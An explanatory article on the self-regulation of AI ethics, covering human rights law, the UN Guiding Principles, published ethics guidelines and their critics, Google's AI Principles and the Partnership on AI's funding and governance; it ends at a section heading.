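# Self-regulation of AI ethics through multi-stakeholder bodies and its limits for protecting fundamental rights

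## Self-regulation, multi-stakeholder bodies and human rights obligations

Self-regulation of AI ethics means that companies that build or sell artificial intelligence write rules for their own conduct, alone or together, without a public authority to enforce them. Since 2016 many of these companies have worked on such rules with campaign groups, academics and governments. They have published ethical principles, joined standing bodies such as the Partnership on AI, set up oversight boards and made pledges to the White House. Over the same period legislators have begun to write binding rules, most prominently the EU's AI Act. Researchers disagree about how far the voluntary arrangements can protect fundamental rights, which are human rights guaranteed by a constitution or, in the EU, by the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

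Workday, a US company that sells recruitment software, lists "Promote fairness and transparency" among its AI principles. Under that heading, it describes a review process for spotting unintended consequences. An applicant wrongly rejected by the software could not show that Workday had breached this principle, because it contains no test of fairness. Even if she could, the principle would not entitle her to a remedy.

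The online tutoring company iTutorGroup was instead bound by a US law that forbids employers to reject applicants for being older. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, sued the company, alleging that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the complaint described an applicant whom the software rejected at once. She reapplied about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled for $365,000 (EEOC, 2023). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI Related Case*, the money went to more than 200 rejected candidates, who could apply again, and the company had to report the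 outcome of each new application to the agency, with reasons whenever it made no offer.

Anti-discrimination law applies to Workday's market too, so the contrast is between statutes and the fairness principle. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black applicant over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023 after, by his estimate, 80 to 100 rejections. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the judge to break up that group, describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday denies discriminating, and after more than three years no court has ruled on whether it did. The applicants may lose, but statutes got them a hearing, and the fairness principle offers no comparable route.

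### From voluntary rules to binding law

The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) defines self-regulation and co-regulation, which lie between a company's promise and a statute. Self-regulation is voluntary and covers guidelines that businesses, unions, non-governmental organisations or associations adopt "amongst themselves and for themselves". In co-regulation, the legislature first passes an act that sets the objectives, entrusts recognised parties in the field with reaching them, and specifies what happens if one of them does not comply. Industry and others then work out the details or how to check compliance. A binding obligation, at the other end of the range from self-regulation, is a legal duty whose breach a court or public authority can establish and sanction.

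Real cases often fall between these points. *Briefing on Better Regulation*, by EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups, points to the European Commission's admission that "pure self-regulation is uncommon", because the Commission usually instigates the agreement or helps bring it about. A company that signs a code to avoid a law acts voluntarily only in a weak sense, though that pressure may also be why the code works. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), which covers television and video platforms, lists a "legislative backstop" (the possibility of a law if the code fails) among the important reasons why companies comply.

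The Audiovisual Media Services Directive encourages codes of conduct. Under Article 4a, reproduced in the *General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*, a code must be broadly accepted by the main stakeholders, set clear objectives, and provide for regular, independent monitoring and for enforcement with proportionate sanctions. Even then, the lawmakers considered that self-regulation may complement the national legislator's obligations but may not replace them.

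The 2003 agreement was stricter, ruling out both self-regulation and co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". Read literally, this exclusion would have settled much of the later argument over AI ethics. But EDRi could not find it in the text that the institutions negotiated in 2015 to replace the agreement, and complained that they had wilfully ignored it in the meantime. The clause is evidence of what the institutions once thought proper, although an individual could never have relied on it against a company.

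### How a multi-stakeholder body works

A multi-stakeholder body is a standing organisation in which companies share membership, and usually board seats, with civil society groups, academics or others. Civil society here means non-commercial organisations outside government, such as rights groups, trade unions and consumer bodies. Members join as organisations, accept the commitments in the founding documents, and can leave at any time. The board commonly reserves seats for each constituency, so the voting rules determine whether companies, or the other constituencies, can block a measure on their own. Funding usually comes from company fees, foundation grants or both. A body that depends on its largest corporate members has a reason not to drive them out, though mixed funding and a balanced board can reduce this problem.

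Some multi-stakeholder bodies publish research and guidance or bring members together to compare practice, while others write a code and assess members against it. For a company, taking part in a discussion is very different from being assessed, even when the same people attend. One organisation can do both. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) describes a call on which members of the Global Network Initiative, a membership body concerned with technology, privacy and free expression, discussed questions that had come up during the body's fifth round of company assessments.

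A multi-stakeholder body's authority rests on its members' consent, and its heaviest sanction is normally expulsion, with the bad publicity that follows. Having rights groups on its board does not by itself bring it closer to legal regulation. It becomes part of co-regulation only when a legislature sets the duty and gives the body a role in carrying it out.

### The parts of a human right

A legal human right has a holder, a party that owes the corresponding duty, a test for when interference is justified, and a remedy. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) explains how these elements fit together under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty the committee monitors. Individuals hold the rights, and the states that have joined the treaty owe the duties, which bind every branch and level of government.

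Most human rights allow some interference, subject to a test with a fixed order. If police scan the faces of a crowd at a demonstration, the state interferes with the right of peaceful assembly when the scanning identifies demonstrators or keeps people away. A law must authorise the scanning, and the police must have a legitimate aim that the relevant treaty recognises, such as public safety. The scanning must also be necessary, which means that the police could not have achieved that aim with a less intrusive measure. The state has to demonstrate this necessity. Finally, the burden on the right must be proportionate to the gain. Storing thousands of faces to find one pickpocket would probably fail this requirement, while a narrow search for an armed suspect might pass. No restriction may destroy the essence of the right, and a few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing.

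The policy institute Chatham House uses this method to answer the complaint that human rights are too vague, or too absolute, to guide AI. In its view, human rights law can permit facial recognition if the system is properly constrained and there are good security reasons for it. Ethical principles rarely come with an agreed procedure of this kind, and courts award no remedies for breaches of ethics. Chatham House nonetheless treats ethics and regulation as complementary, with ethics preceding and supplementing regulation.

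The UN Human Rights Committee expects a state to remedy a violation by stopping it, if it is continuing, and making reparation to the individual. Reparation generally includes compensation and may also include restitution, a public apology or a change in the law. Failure to investigate an allegation may itself be a separate breach. The committee also acknowledges that violations continue in countries whose legal systems formally offer every remedy, presumably because the remedies do not work in practice.

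### Why the treaties reach companies indirectly

States, not companies, negotiate and ratify human rights treaties. The obligations in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights therefore lack what the UN Human Rights Committee calls "direct horizontal effect", meaning that one private party cannot invoke them against another under international law. However, the committee added that a state fulfils its own duty only if it also protects people against private actors, for example from discrimination in work and housing. A government that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent, punish or redress discrimination by companies can itself be in violation of the covenant.

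People are normally protected against companies through national law. The state owes the treaty duty, parliament passes a statute that binds the company, and an injured person sues or complains under that statute. If the statute has gaps, so does the protection. The US age discrimination act, for example, covers only employees, and Akin Gump found the iTutorGroup settlement notable partly because the company treats its tutors as independent contractors. However, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights observed in *ICESCR General Comment No 24* that some jurisdictions let individuals bring claims for violations of those rights directly against businesses.

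### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, address the gap between what treaties require of states and what companies do to people. They have three pillars: states must protect people against abuse by businesses, companies should respect human rights, and victims must have access to effective remedy. Under the first pillar, states should consider a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. This phrase presupposes that a state has considered both mandatory and voluntary measures, though supporters and critics of voluntary bodies can each cite the part that suits them.

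Human rights due diligence, the central idea for companies, is a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights. A company assesses its actual and potential effects on people, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked, and communicates the results. It should consult the people it may affect and must consider risks to them as well as to itself. Doing good elsewhere does not offset a failure to respect rights, so joining an ethics body does not make up for a discriminatory product.

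A company that caused or contributed to a harm should help to put it right. If the harm is only linked to its product through a business partner, the company should use its influence over the partner but need not provide the remedy itself. For a vendor like Workday, whose customers switch on and configure the screening features, responsibility for a wrongful rejection would depend largely on whether its software contributed to the rejection or a customer produced it with a neutral tool.

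Corporate practice falls well short of the model. Chatham House found that companies' AI assessments commonly cover only a few rights, such as privacy, stop once the product launches, and leave out public reporting of the risks identified. They also commonly weigh risks to people against expected benefits, although due diligence would require companies to reduce those risks. AI agents, which take actions and pass tasks to one another, make rights harder to protect. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argues, as Yang reports, that people may struggle to identify, document or contest the harm an agent does them, which weakens their right to a remedy. She proposes assessing each use separately, starting with fields such as policing and immigration enforcement, where the people affected are least able to push back.

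The third pillar treats courts as the core of remedy and complaint mechanisms outside the courts as support. Principle 30 applies directly to multi-stakeholder bodies. If a body's commitments are based on human rights standards, it should ensure that when a member breaks those commitments, affected people can complain to the member, the body or both. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective complaint mechanism.

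| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and no party can interfere with its fair conduct |
| Accessible | They know it exists and get help with barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal |
| Predictable | It has a known procedure, a rough timetable and clear possible outcomes |
| Equitable | Complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need |
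| Transparent | Parties hear how their case is progressing, and the public can judge overall performance |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes accord with international human rights |
| A source of continuous learning | Those who run it use past complaints to prevent new harm |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Users have a say in its design, and the parties seek solutions through dialogue |

The first seven apply to any mechanism outside the courts, including state-run ones. The eighth applies only to mechanisms that companies help to administer.

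The United Nations text creates no new obligations in international law. It says states "must" protect people from abuse and take steps to secure a remedy, which treaties already require of them. Nearly everything else is a "should", including the whole corporate responsibility to respect rights, the due diligence process and the criteria of Principle 31. A company that skips due diligence therefore breaks no law unless a legislature has made it compulsory. Chatham House noted that some European countries and the EU were beginning to do this for larger businesses. A company's published promise may also gain some indirect force through consumer law if a regulator treats a false promise as deception.

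### Five questions

These elements lead to five questions about any arrangement said to protect people from harm by AI. The questions apply to statutes as much as to codes, because an unenforced law may protect people less than a code enforced by a determined inspector.

1. *Who sets the standard?* States agree on the text of human rights treaties, and courts and committees interpret it. Under self-regulation the party that owes the duty also writes it, and can write down what it already does. In a multi-stakeholder body the answer depends on the board seats, the voting rules and the money.

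2. *Is it precise enough to be breached?* The test for justified interference lets an outsider conclude that a state has failed it. US employment law has a comparable sequence for hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group, which *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami's law review, sets out. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, and the applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused. "Promote fairness" has no such steps.

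3. *Who checks?* The UN Human Rights Committee requires investigation by independent and impartial bodies, and the EU's media directive asks for independent monitoring of codes. Due diligence, by contrast, is mainly a company's check on itself. An outside assessor improves on that only with access to the systems and records that matter.

4. *What follows a breach?* A state's duty to protect includes punishing abuse, and the media directive expects sanctions even from voluntary codes. The possible answers run from nothing, through private advice, publicity and expulsion, to a fine or a court order.

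5. *What can an injured person obtain?* Remedy is a separate part of a human right because punishing the wrongdoer may do nothing for the victim. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reported an agreement with Earnest Operations, a lender that had allegedly failed to guard against discriminatory results from its AI lending models. Earnest had to change its practices and report regularly on its compliance, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), the $2.5 million went to the state. In the iTutorGroup case the money went to the people whom the software had turned away.

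## The ethics guidelines of 2016 to 2020 and their critics

A published list of ethical principles is the simplest kind of self-regulation in AI. An organisation states the values it thinks AI should serve, usually without setting up a body to apply them. A British research council issued principles for robotics in 2010, but such lists became common only after 2016. The legal scholar Kinfe Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch had 173 guidelines in its inventory in January 2024, only six of them added since April 2020. He warns against treating the inventory as conclusive, and governments such as Saudi Arabia's have issued principles more recently, but most of the guidelines appeared within about four years.

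### What the guidelines contained

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, investigated whether these documents agreed with one another. Because no database of guidelines existed, they searched four web pages that collect links, went through Google results for six phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and followed references in the documents they found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. Twenty came from the US and 14 from the UK, but none from an individual African or South American country. They considered documents in only five European languages and acknowledged that their search may have favoured English.

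One researcher tagged passages in all 84 documents, and two then grouped the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | What the documents disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Whether to disclose source code, uses of data, limitations or likely effects |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether the aim is to remove bias, widen access to AI or let people appeal |
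| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Which harms count, and whether benefits can outweigh them |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry should answer for harm |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical safeguards, more research or new law |

These counts record mentions rather than commitments. Jobin and colleagues filed redress, remedy and the right to challenge a decision under justice and fairness, so a company that promised only to avoid bias counted towards the 68 as much as one that promised an appeal. Companies also wrote about discrimination less often than about fairness or bias, although discrimination is the term with a legal definition. To make AI more transparent, companies mostly proposed technical tools, which they could control themselves, whereas data protection authorities and non-profit organisations were the main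 advocates of audits.

The principles can also conflict. Developers may reduce bias by collecting larger and more varied datasets, but protecting privacy requires giving people more control over their data. The review found no settled view on which principle should prevail or who should decide.

Many guidelines also refer to human rights. A larger review of 116 documents by Ienca and Vayena, published by the Council of Europe, found that slightly more than half recommended promoting human rights or warned against violating them. In *Emerging Consensus on ‘Ethical AI’*, Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons (2021) selected 15 guidelines that were strongest on human rights and on global health, and assessed them against the principles of equality, participation and accountability and against the right to privacy.

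About half of the 15 guidelines were based on international human rights law and included the key principles, though the reviewers thought even these should explain better how to apply them. The guidelines that used an ethics framework were much weaker. They often treated accountability as transparency and left out enforcement and the participation of affected people. They also focused on one right, privacy, and gave little attention to inequality and discrimination.

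*Emerging Consensus on 'Ethical AI'* argues that the term "human rights" was changing its meaning as a result. Drafters kept the term but dropped most of the duties and remedies that come with a legal right, and so many organisations did this that the reduced version was becoming the accepted standard for "ethical" practice. The two reviewers call these references to human rights "a rhetorical device to obscure the absence of enforceable standards". The wording alone cannot show that drafters meant to obscure anything, and some may have just written about the right they knew best. But the omissions are striking because the sample was chosen for its strength on human rights, and guidelines outside it probably do worse.

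In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) offers a less sinister reason for the attention to privacy, which is that engineers have developed technical fixes for it or think they can. He compared 21 major guidelines and found that privacy, accountability and fairness, all aims of this kind, each appeared in 17. Protection for whistleblowers, which no software can provide, appeared in two.

### Why principles work better in medicine

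The principles of AI ethics closely resemble those of medical ethics, which have influenced how doctors are trained and how hospitals make decisions. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI developers cannot expect the same success, because medicine supports its principles with duties and institutions that AI development lacks.

Doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, meaning a legal obligation to act in their best interests. Private AI companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. The people whom a system affects may not even be customers. The customers for Workday's recruitment software, for example, are employers, and rejected applicants have no professional relationship with the developers.

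Medicine has also drawn specific rules from a long record of failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study in the US, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Software developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. Their professional bodies, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt finds them shorter and more theoretical than the American Medical Association's.

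Even a developer who wants to follow a principle has to work out what it requires. One team may take fairness in hiring to mean that men and women are selected at equal rates, and another that the software is equally accurate for both. A system can satisfy one definition and fail the other. Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people with different political and philosophical beliefs can reasonably disagree about them. Hospitals deal with such disagreements through ethics committees, precedents and peer review. AI companies have few tested equivalents, so each decides for itself what to build, and their disagreements are hard to see because they all use the word "fairness".

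Finally, a medical board can take away a doctor's licence and a patient can sue for malpractice, whereas a developer expelled from the ACM can keep working because the job generally requires no licence.

Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals also have budgets to meet and that private companies develop many treatments. He replies that strict regulation prevents medical institutions from putting profit ahead of patients' vital interests. The reply is persuasive, but it attributes to law much of what the comparison with medicine credits to the medical profession. He therefore proposes licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, along with independent audits and binding accountability structures. He also wants ethics to cover companies and their business models, since developers can rarely do more than their employers allow.

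### The charge of ethics washing

Mittelstadt notes that a company can sign a weak guideline at no cost and immediately improve its reputation. Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing mean that they use talk of ethics in this way, to look responsible and to delay or weaken regulation.

Hagendorff begins with the guidelines' lack of enforcement. A company that breaks its own guideline may lose some of its reputation or its membership of an association, but he considers neither much of a threat. He thinks weak enforcement is part of what makes guidelines appealing to companies. By publishing guidelines, companies suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself and that specific laws are unnecessary. Google did ask for more concrete laws, but he considers its requests vague.

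It is easy to confirm from the documents that the guidelines carry no sanctions, but harder to show that they delayed legislation. Hagendorff bases his claim that they did mainly on the companies' incentives. Later evidence is mixed. The EU's expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019, which one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called ethics washing, but the EU later passed the AI Act. Yilma therefore describes some principles as a temporary stop on the way to law, but adds that legislation remains rare outside Europe, where principles still fill the gap. Neither outcome shows what legislators would have done without the guidelines.

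Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, gave the charge its best-known form in a 2018 chapter entitled *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. He argued that ethics had become the "easy" or "soft" option for those unable or unwilling to regulate properly. His title also refers to "ethics shopping", the practice of picking whichever set of principles is most convenient. But Wagner did not want companies to abandon ethics. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca, he said they should either work with human rights and governance or take ethics seriously, and listed what a serious framework needs:

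- participation by people outside the organisation
- external oversight
- transparent decision-making
- a list of standards that is not arbitrary

His last condition was that ethics must not replace fundamental rights. This condition matters most to someone seeking a remedy, because a company can meet the first four and still give an injured person nothing. The first four would still rule out a guideline that a company writes, interprets and checks alone.

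In 2018 Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration, which applies existing human rights standards on equality and non-discrimination to machine learning. Staff from large technology companies helped to draft it. According to an article on Amnesty's website a year later, none of those companies would endorse it publicly, and company representatives had told the writer that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable". The representatives are unnamed, and the writer is a campaigner on the other side of the argument. Still, the declaration contained few new demands, so the companies seem to have objected to a text that others could use to judge their conduct.

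According to the article, Microsoft had refused two facial recognition contracts because of human rights concerns, but other companies were not reporting how their ethics initiatives had stopped a product or affected a contract. Without such reports, outsiders cannot distinguish an effective internal process from a public relations exercise.

### Do codes of ethics change developers' decisions?

Besides companies, guidelines are also supposed to influence the people who write software. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US.

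The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios drawn from developers' online questions, an earlier study of business ethics and recent scandals. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. In one, a developer with unfinished work could either stay late at the office or copy the company's code onto a personal drive to continue at home.

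The ACM code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or for professionals. In the scenario about taking source code home, 27 of the 29 students who saw the ACM code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it. The ACM code could hardly have raised that share, but opinion was much more divided in other scenarios.

Familiarity with a real scandal seemed to matter more. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen affair, in which the carmaker's software cheated emissions tests. Nineteen students mentioned the affair afterwards, and none had been willing to build the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing. But this comparison was not randomised, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

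The experiment is too limited to support the conclusion Hagendorff draws from it, that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero". With groups this small, McNamara and colleagues could have missed a modest effect, and they measured what people said they would do at an imaginary company. The control group had also heard that ethics was central to its employer, so the experiment tested only what the text of a code adds to a general appeal to ethics. In earlier research in other fields, several studies found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, while others found no effect. A meta-analysis cited by Mittelstadt may explain the difference. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them.

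A later experiment measured the software that people built. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, write an algorithm to predict the maths performance of 20,000 people from information in job applications. Some engineers received good training data. Others received data from an unrepresentative sample, either alone, with a simple reminder about possible bias, or with the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct the problem.

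Better data did the most to reduce bias. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making the errors less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given the paper did not follow its advice, and they produced worse algorithms than people who had received only the reminder. The experiment does not repeat the ACM test exactly, because a reminder is not a code of ethics, but it suggests that raising awareness of bias is a poor substitute for giving engineers better data.

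Procedures may work better than statements. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied projects in which developers had to use RESOLVEDD, a method borrowed from business ethics. Using it led them to take more responsibility. By contrast, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups whose staff sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to address them in their products.

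Developers now also give ethical instructions to AI agents that write code. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 configuration files for such agents from 8,893 open-source projects. They used two language models to find statements that matched Australia's voluntary AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. Such statements appeared in 39.4% of the files. Most were concrete rules. Those on accountability, for instance, usually required a human to approve the agent's action, a requirement that is far easier to breach than an instruction to be accountable.

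Many of these rules may just reflect good engineering practice, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow them. Most protect developers, maintainers and other contributors, and few mention the public. The rules on fairness are mainly about making software accessible to disabled people and adapting it to other languages and regions. The exercise shows that developers can make principles precise but tend to do so for the people closest to them.

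### The defence of ethics

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that some critics had gone too far by dismissing ethics altogether because companies had misused it. These critics accept the companies' own definition of ethics as a set of guidelines or an advisory board. Moral philosophy is much broader and covers what people owe one another and why, including whether a company should build a product at all and whether existing law is just. The critics need such reasoning themselves, since the claim that companies should not escape regulation is a moral one.

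The philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes "hard ethics", which helps to shape or challenge the law, from "soft ethics", which concerns what an organisation should do beyond complying with it. For example, data protection law may permit a company to infer from shopping records that a customer is pregnant, but the company must still decide whether it should send her advertisements for baby clothes. Legislators cannot anticipate every such choice, and a company that cares only about compliance will make some of them badly.

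In *From What to How* (2019), Jessica Morley, Floridi and colleagues argue that a shared framework of principles also makes it easier for designers to cooperate, though they call the consensus behind it fragile and admit a large gap between principles and practice.

These replies do not answer much of the criticism. One can accept Bietti's defence of moral reasoning and still think that most published guidelines protect nobody. Floridi's soft ethics presupposes adequate law, and where none exists, companies have nothing to go beyond. Amnesty agrees that guidelines are useful when they demand more than existing rights do, but objects to companies using them to demand less. Saslow and Lorenz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, go further and argue for putting human rights at the centre of the debate, because they offer a clearer legal basis and a path to remedies. Karen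 Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna have proposed a system of governance along similar lines.

### Google's AI Principles

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military. Dozens resigned the following month. On 7 June, as Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported, the company responded with a set of principles. Google's *AI Principles* included a list of applications that it would not pursue:

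1. technologies likely to cause overall harm
2. weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people
3. surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

This was more specific than most guidelines, and it resembled a set of red lines, meaning uses ruled out whatever safeguards are offered. But some exclusions were firmer than others. Google could still develop a technology with a material risk of harm "where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and Google itself would judge whether they did. An outsider could apply the weapons exclusion more easily, but it covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. It was debatable whether that included software for analysing drone footage,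 the subject of the original protest.

Google let the Maven contract lapse and issued its principles after staff protests, so the principles recorded a concession that employees had already won. Later in 2018, news emerged of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Amnesty International credited employees and human rights groups, rather than the principles, with apparently deterring the project. In both cases, people's vital interests largely depended on developers' personal convictions and the company's fear of bad publicity. Mittelstadt finds such dependence unacceptable.

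On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Bloomberg reporters had screenshots of the earlier page, and *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) describes what was removed. When asked for comment, Google referred the reporters to a blog post by senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika. According to Fortune (2025), the executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

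In the new text, quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with what users want, social responsibility, and generally recognised standards of human rights and international law. In 2018 Google treated a conflict with human rights as a reason not to build something, but since 2025 human rights have been one of several considerations in how it builds the technology. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the digital rights group EPIC called the new text vague and accused the company of breaking its promise.

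Google could change its standard instead of breaching it. The company needed no one's agreement, and people who had relied on the exclusions had no way to challenge the decision. A parliament can repeal a law too, but only by a public vote, and courts apply the law until then. The objection to a company deciding alone how long its promise lasts does not depend on whether Google should do military work. The executives may sincerely believe that democracies need such technology, and many people would agree with them.

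The exclusions may still have had some value. Employees could quote them to their managers, and the public could see from their removal that the company had changed its position. Without a published list, the change could have gone unnoticed.

### The precedent of internet bills of rights

Attempts to govern a technology by declaration predate AI principles. From the early 2000s, campaign groups, governments and companies drafted "internet bills of rights", which adapted human rights to life online. Many appeared after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed mass surveillance by the US and its allies. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, called for a digital Magna Carta. The campaign that followed produced the Contract for the Web in 2019, a set of nine principles that Yilma says has since lost prominence.

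In some ways these declarations were better designed than the AI guidelines. They drew on international human rights law and on rights that courts had already recognised. Some set out duties for technology companies, which international law does not do directly. The public and other interested groups were also invited to help draft many of them. Most still achieved little, so better wording or wider consultation alone probably cannot fix the faults of AI guidelines.

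Yilma attributes the failure to the lack of a lasting institutional process. Each group issued its own declaration, rarely discussed it with the others, and moved on when attention turned to a new technology. He sees the same pattern in AI ethics and fears that companies will define contested ideas such as fairness to suit themselves. He suggests that international bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD could coordinate the work and keep it going. Coordination might settle what the principles mean, but it would not make them enforceable, and both organisations' AI principles are voluntary. In 2014 Brazil instead passed a binding law, the Marco Civil da Internet, with rules on internet access, equal treatment of online traffic and the liability of online intermediaries. Yilma finds that, apart from that law and a series of UN resolutions, the momentum after Snowden faded or passed into the debate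 about newer technologies.

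## The Partnership on AI and the resignation of Access Now

According to Yilma, the internet bills of rights failed because they had no lasting institution behind them. AI ethics has had such an institution since 2016, the Partnership on AI. In this US non-profit, technology companies, rights groups, universities and media organisations discuss the effects of AI and develop guidance. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of member companies, and that the Partnership's publications could not match Access Now's call for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

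### Founding and funding

Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016, and Apple joined the board in January 2017. Fortune (2016) reported that it would conduct research and recommend best practices on issues such as fairness, transparency, privacy and reliability. According to the announcement, the Partnership did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's representative on the board, expected it to "improve customer trust and benefit society", so the founders had a commercial reason as well as a public one.

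According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, the founding companies and Apple first supported it with multi-year grants. Every company that joins now contributes annually. The Partnership treats these payments as charitable gifts for general running costs, which prevents a company from tying its money to a particular project. It also accepts separate funding for specific projects, according to its *Our Funding* page. The rule on company gifts limits only one kind of influence, because a dissatisfied company can still stop giving.

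Tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that the Partnership received $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent $3.8 million. The surplus from these early grants gave it some protection against losing a contributor, but that protection shrank as the Partnership ran a deficit in each of the next five years and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. Revenue recovered to $9.0 million in 2024.

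Companies provided 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropic funders 47%, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The chart for the previous year gives companies 80%, but its percentages are the same as those in the expenses chart beside it, so it may be a mistake. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders. The Partnership depends on companies less than it did at the start, but foundations could not easily replace the companies' money.

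### Members and board

An older version of the Partnership on AI's website reported more than 100 partners in 13 countries, over half of them non-profit. The organisation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 128 partners in 16 countries, and its *Our Partners* page listed 142 by mid-2026.

"Non-profit" is a much broader category than civil society. It includes universities, professional associations and bodies close to business, such as Software.org, the foundation of the software industry's trade association. Civil society groups therefore may not be a majority even when most members are non-profits.

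The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. The board began with six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. Its *Updated Bylaws Expand Size and Grow Diversity of Voices on Board* describes a later revision that opened the company seats to firms other than the founders and counted public bodies and universities as non-profits. The board planned to grow to 18 members. In December 2025 it had 17, eight of them from companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine included Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union and Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers' rights appointed that August.

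Executives from Microsoft and then Apple chaired the Partnership on AI's board for most of its first decade. In 2026 the Partnership appointed Jatin Aythora, head of research and development at the BBC, as chair. One of the two vice-chairs comes from the bank Capital One, and the other, Nicol Turner Lee, founded the AI Equity Lab.

On an evenly divided board, neither side can win a majority vote without at least one director from the other. This matters less at the Partnership on AI than it would in a body whose board writes the rules, because the directors approve the overall strategy and admit new partners but do not decide the content of individual reports. The Partnership says this is meant to stop them from dictating findings that conflict with the founding companies' profits. In October 2025, it launched an advisory council of outside experts to support its independence.

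### From working group to published guidance

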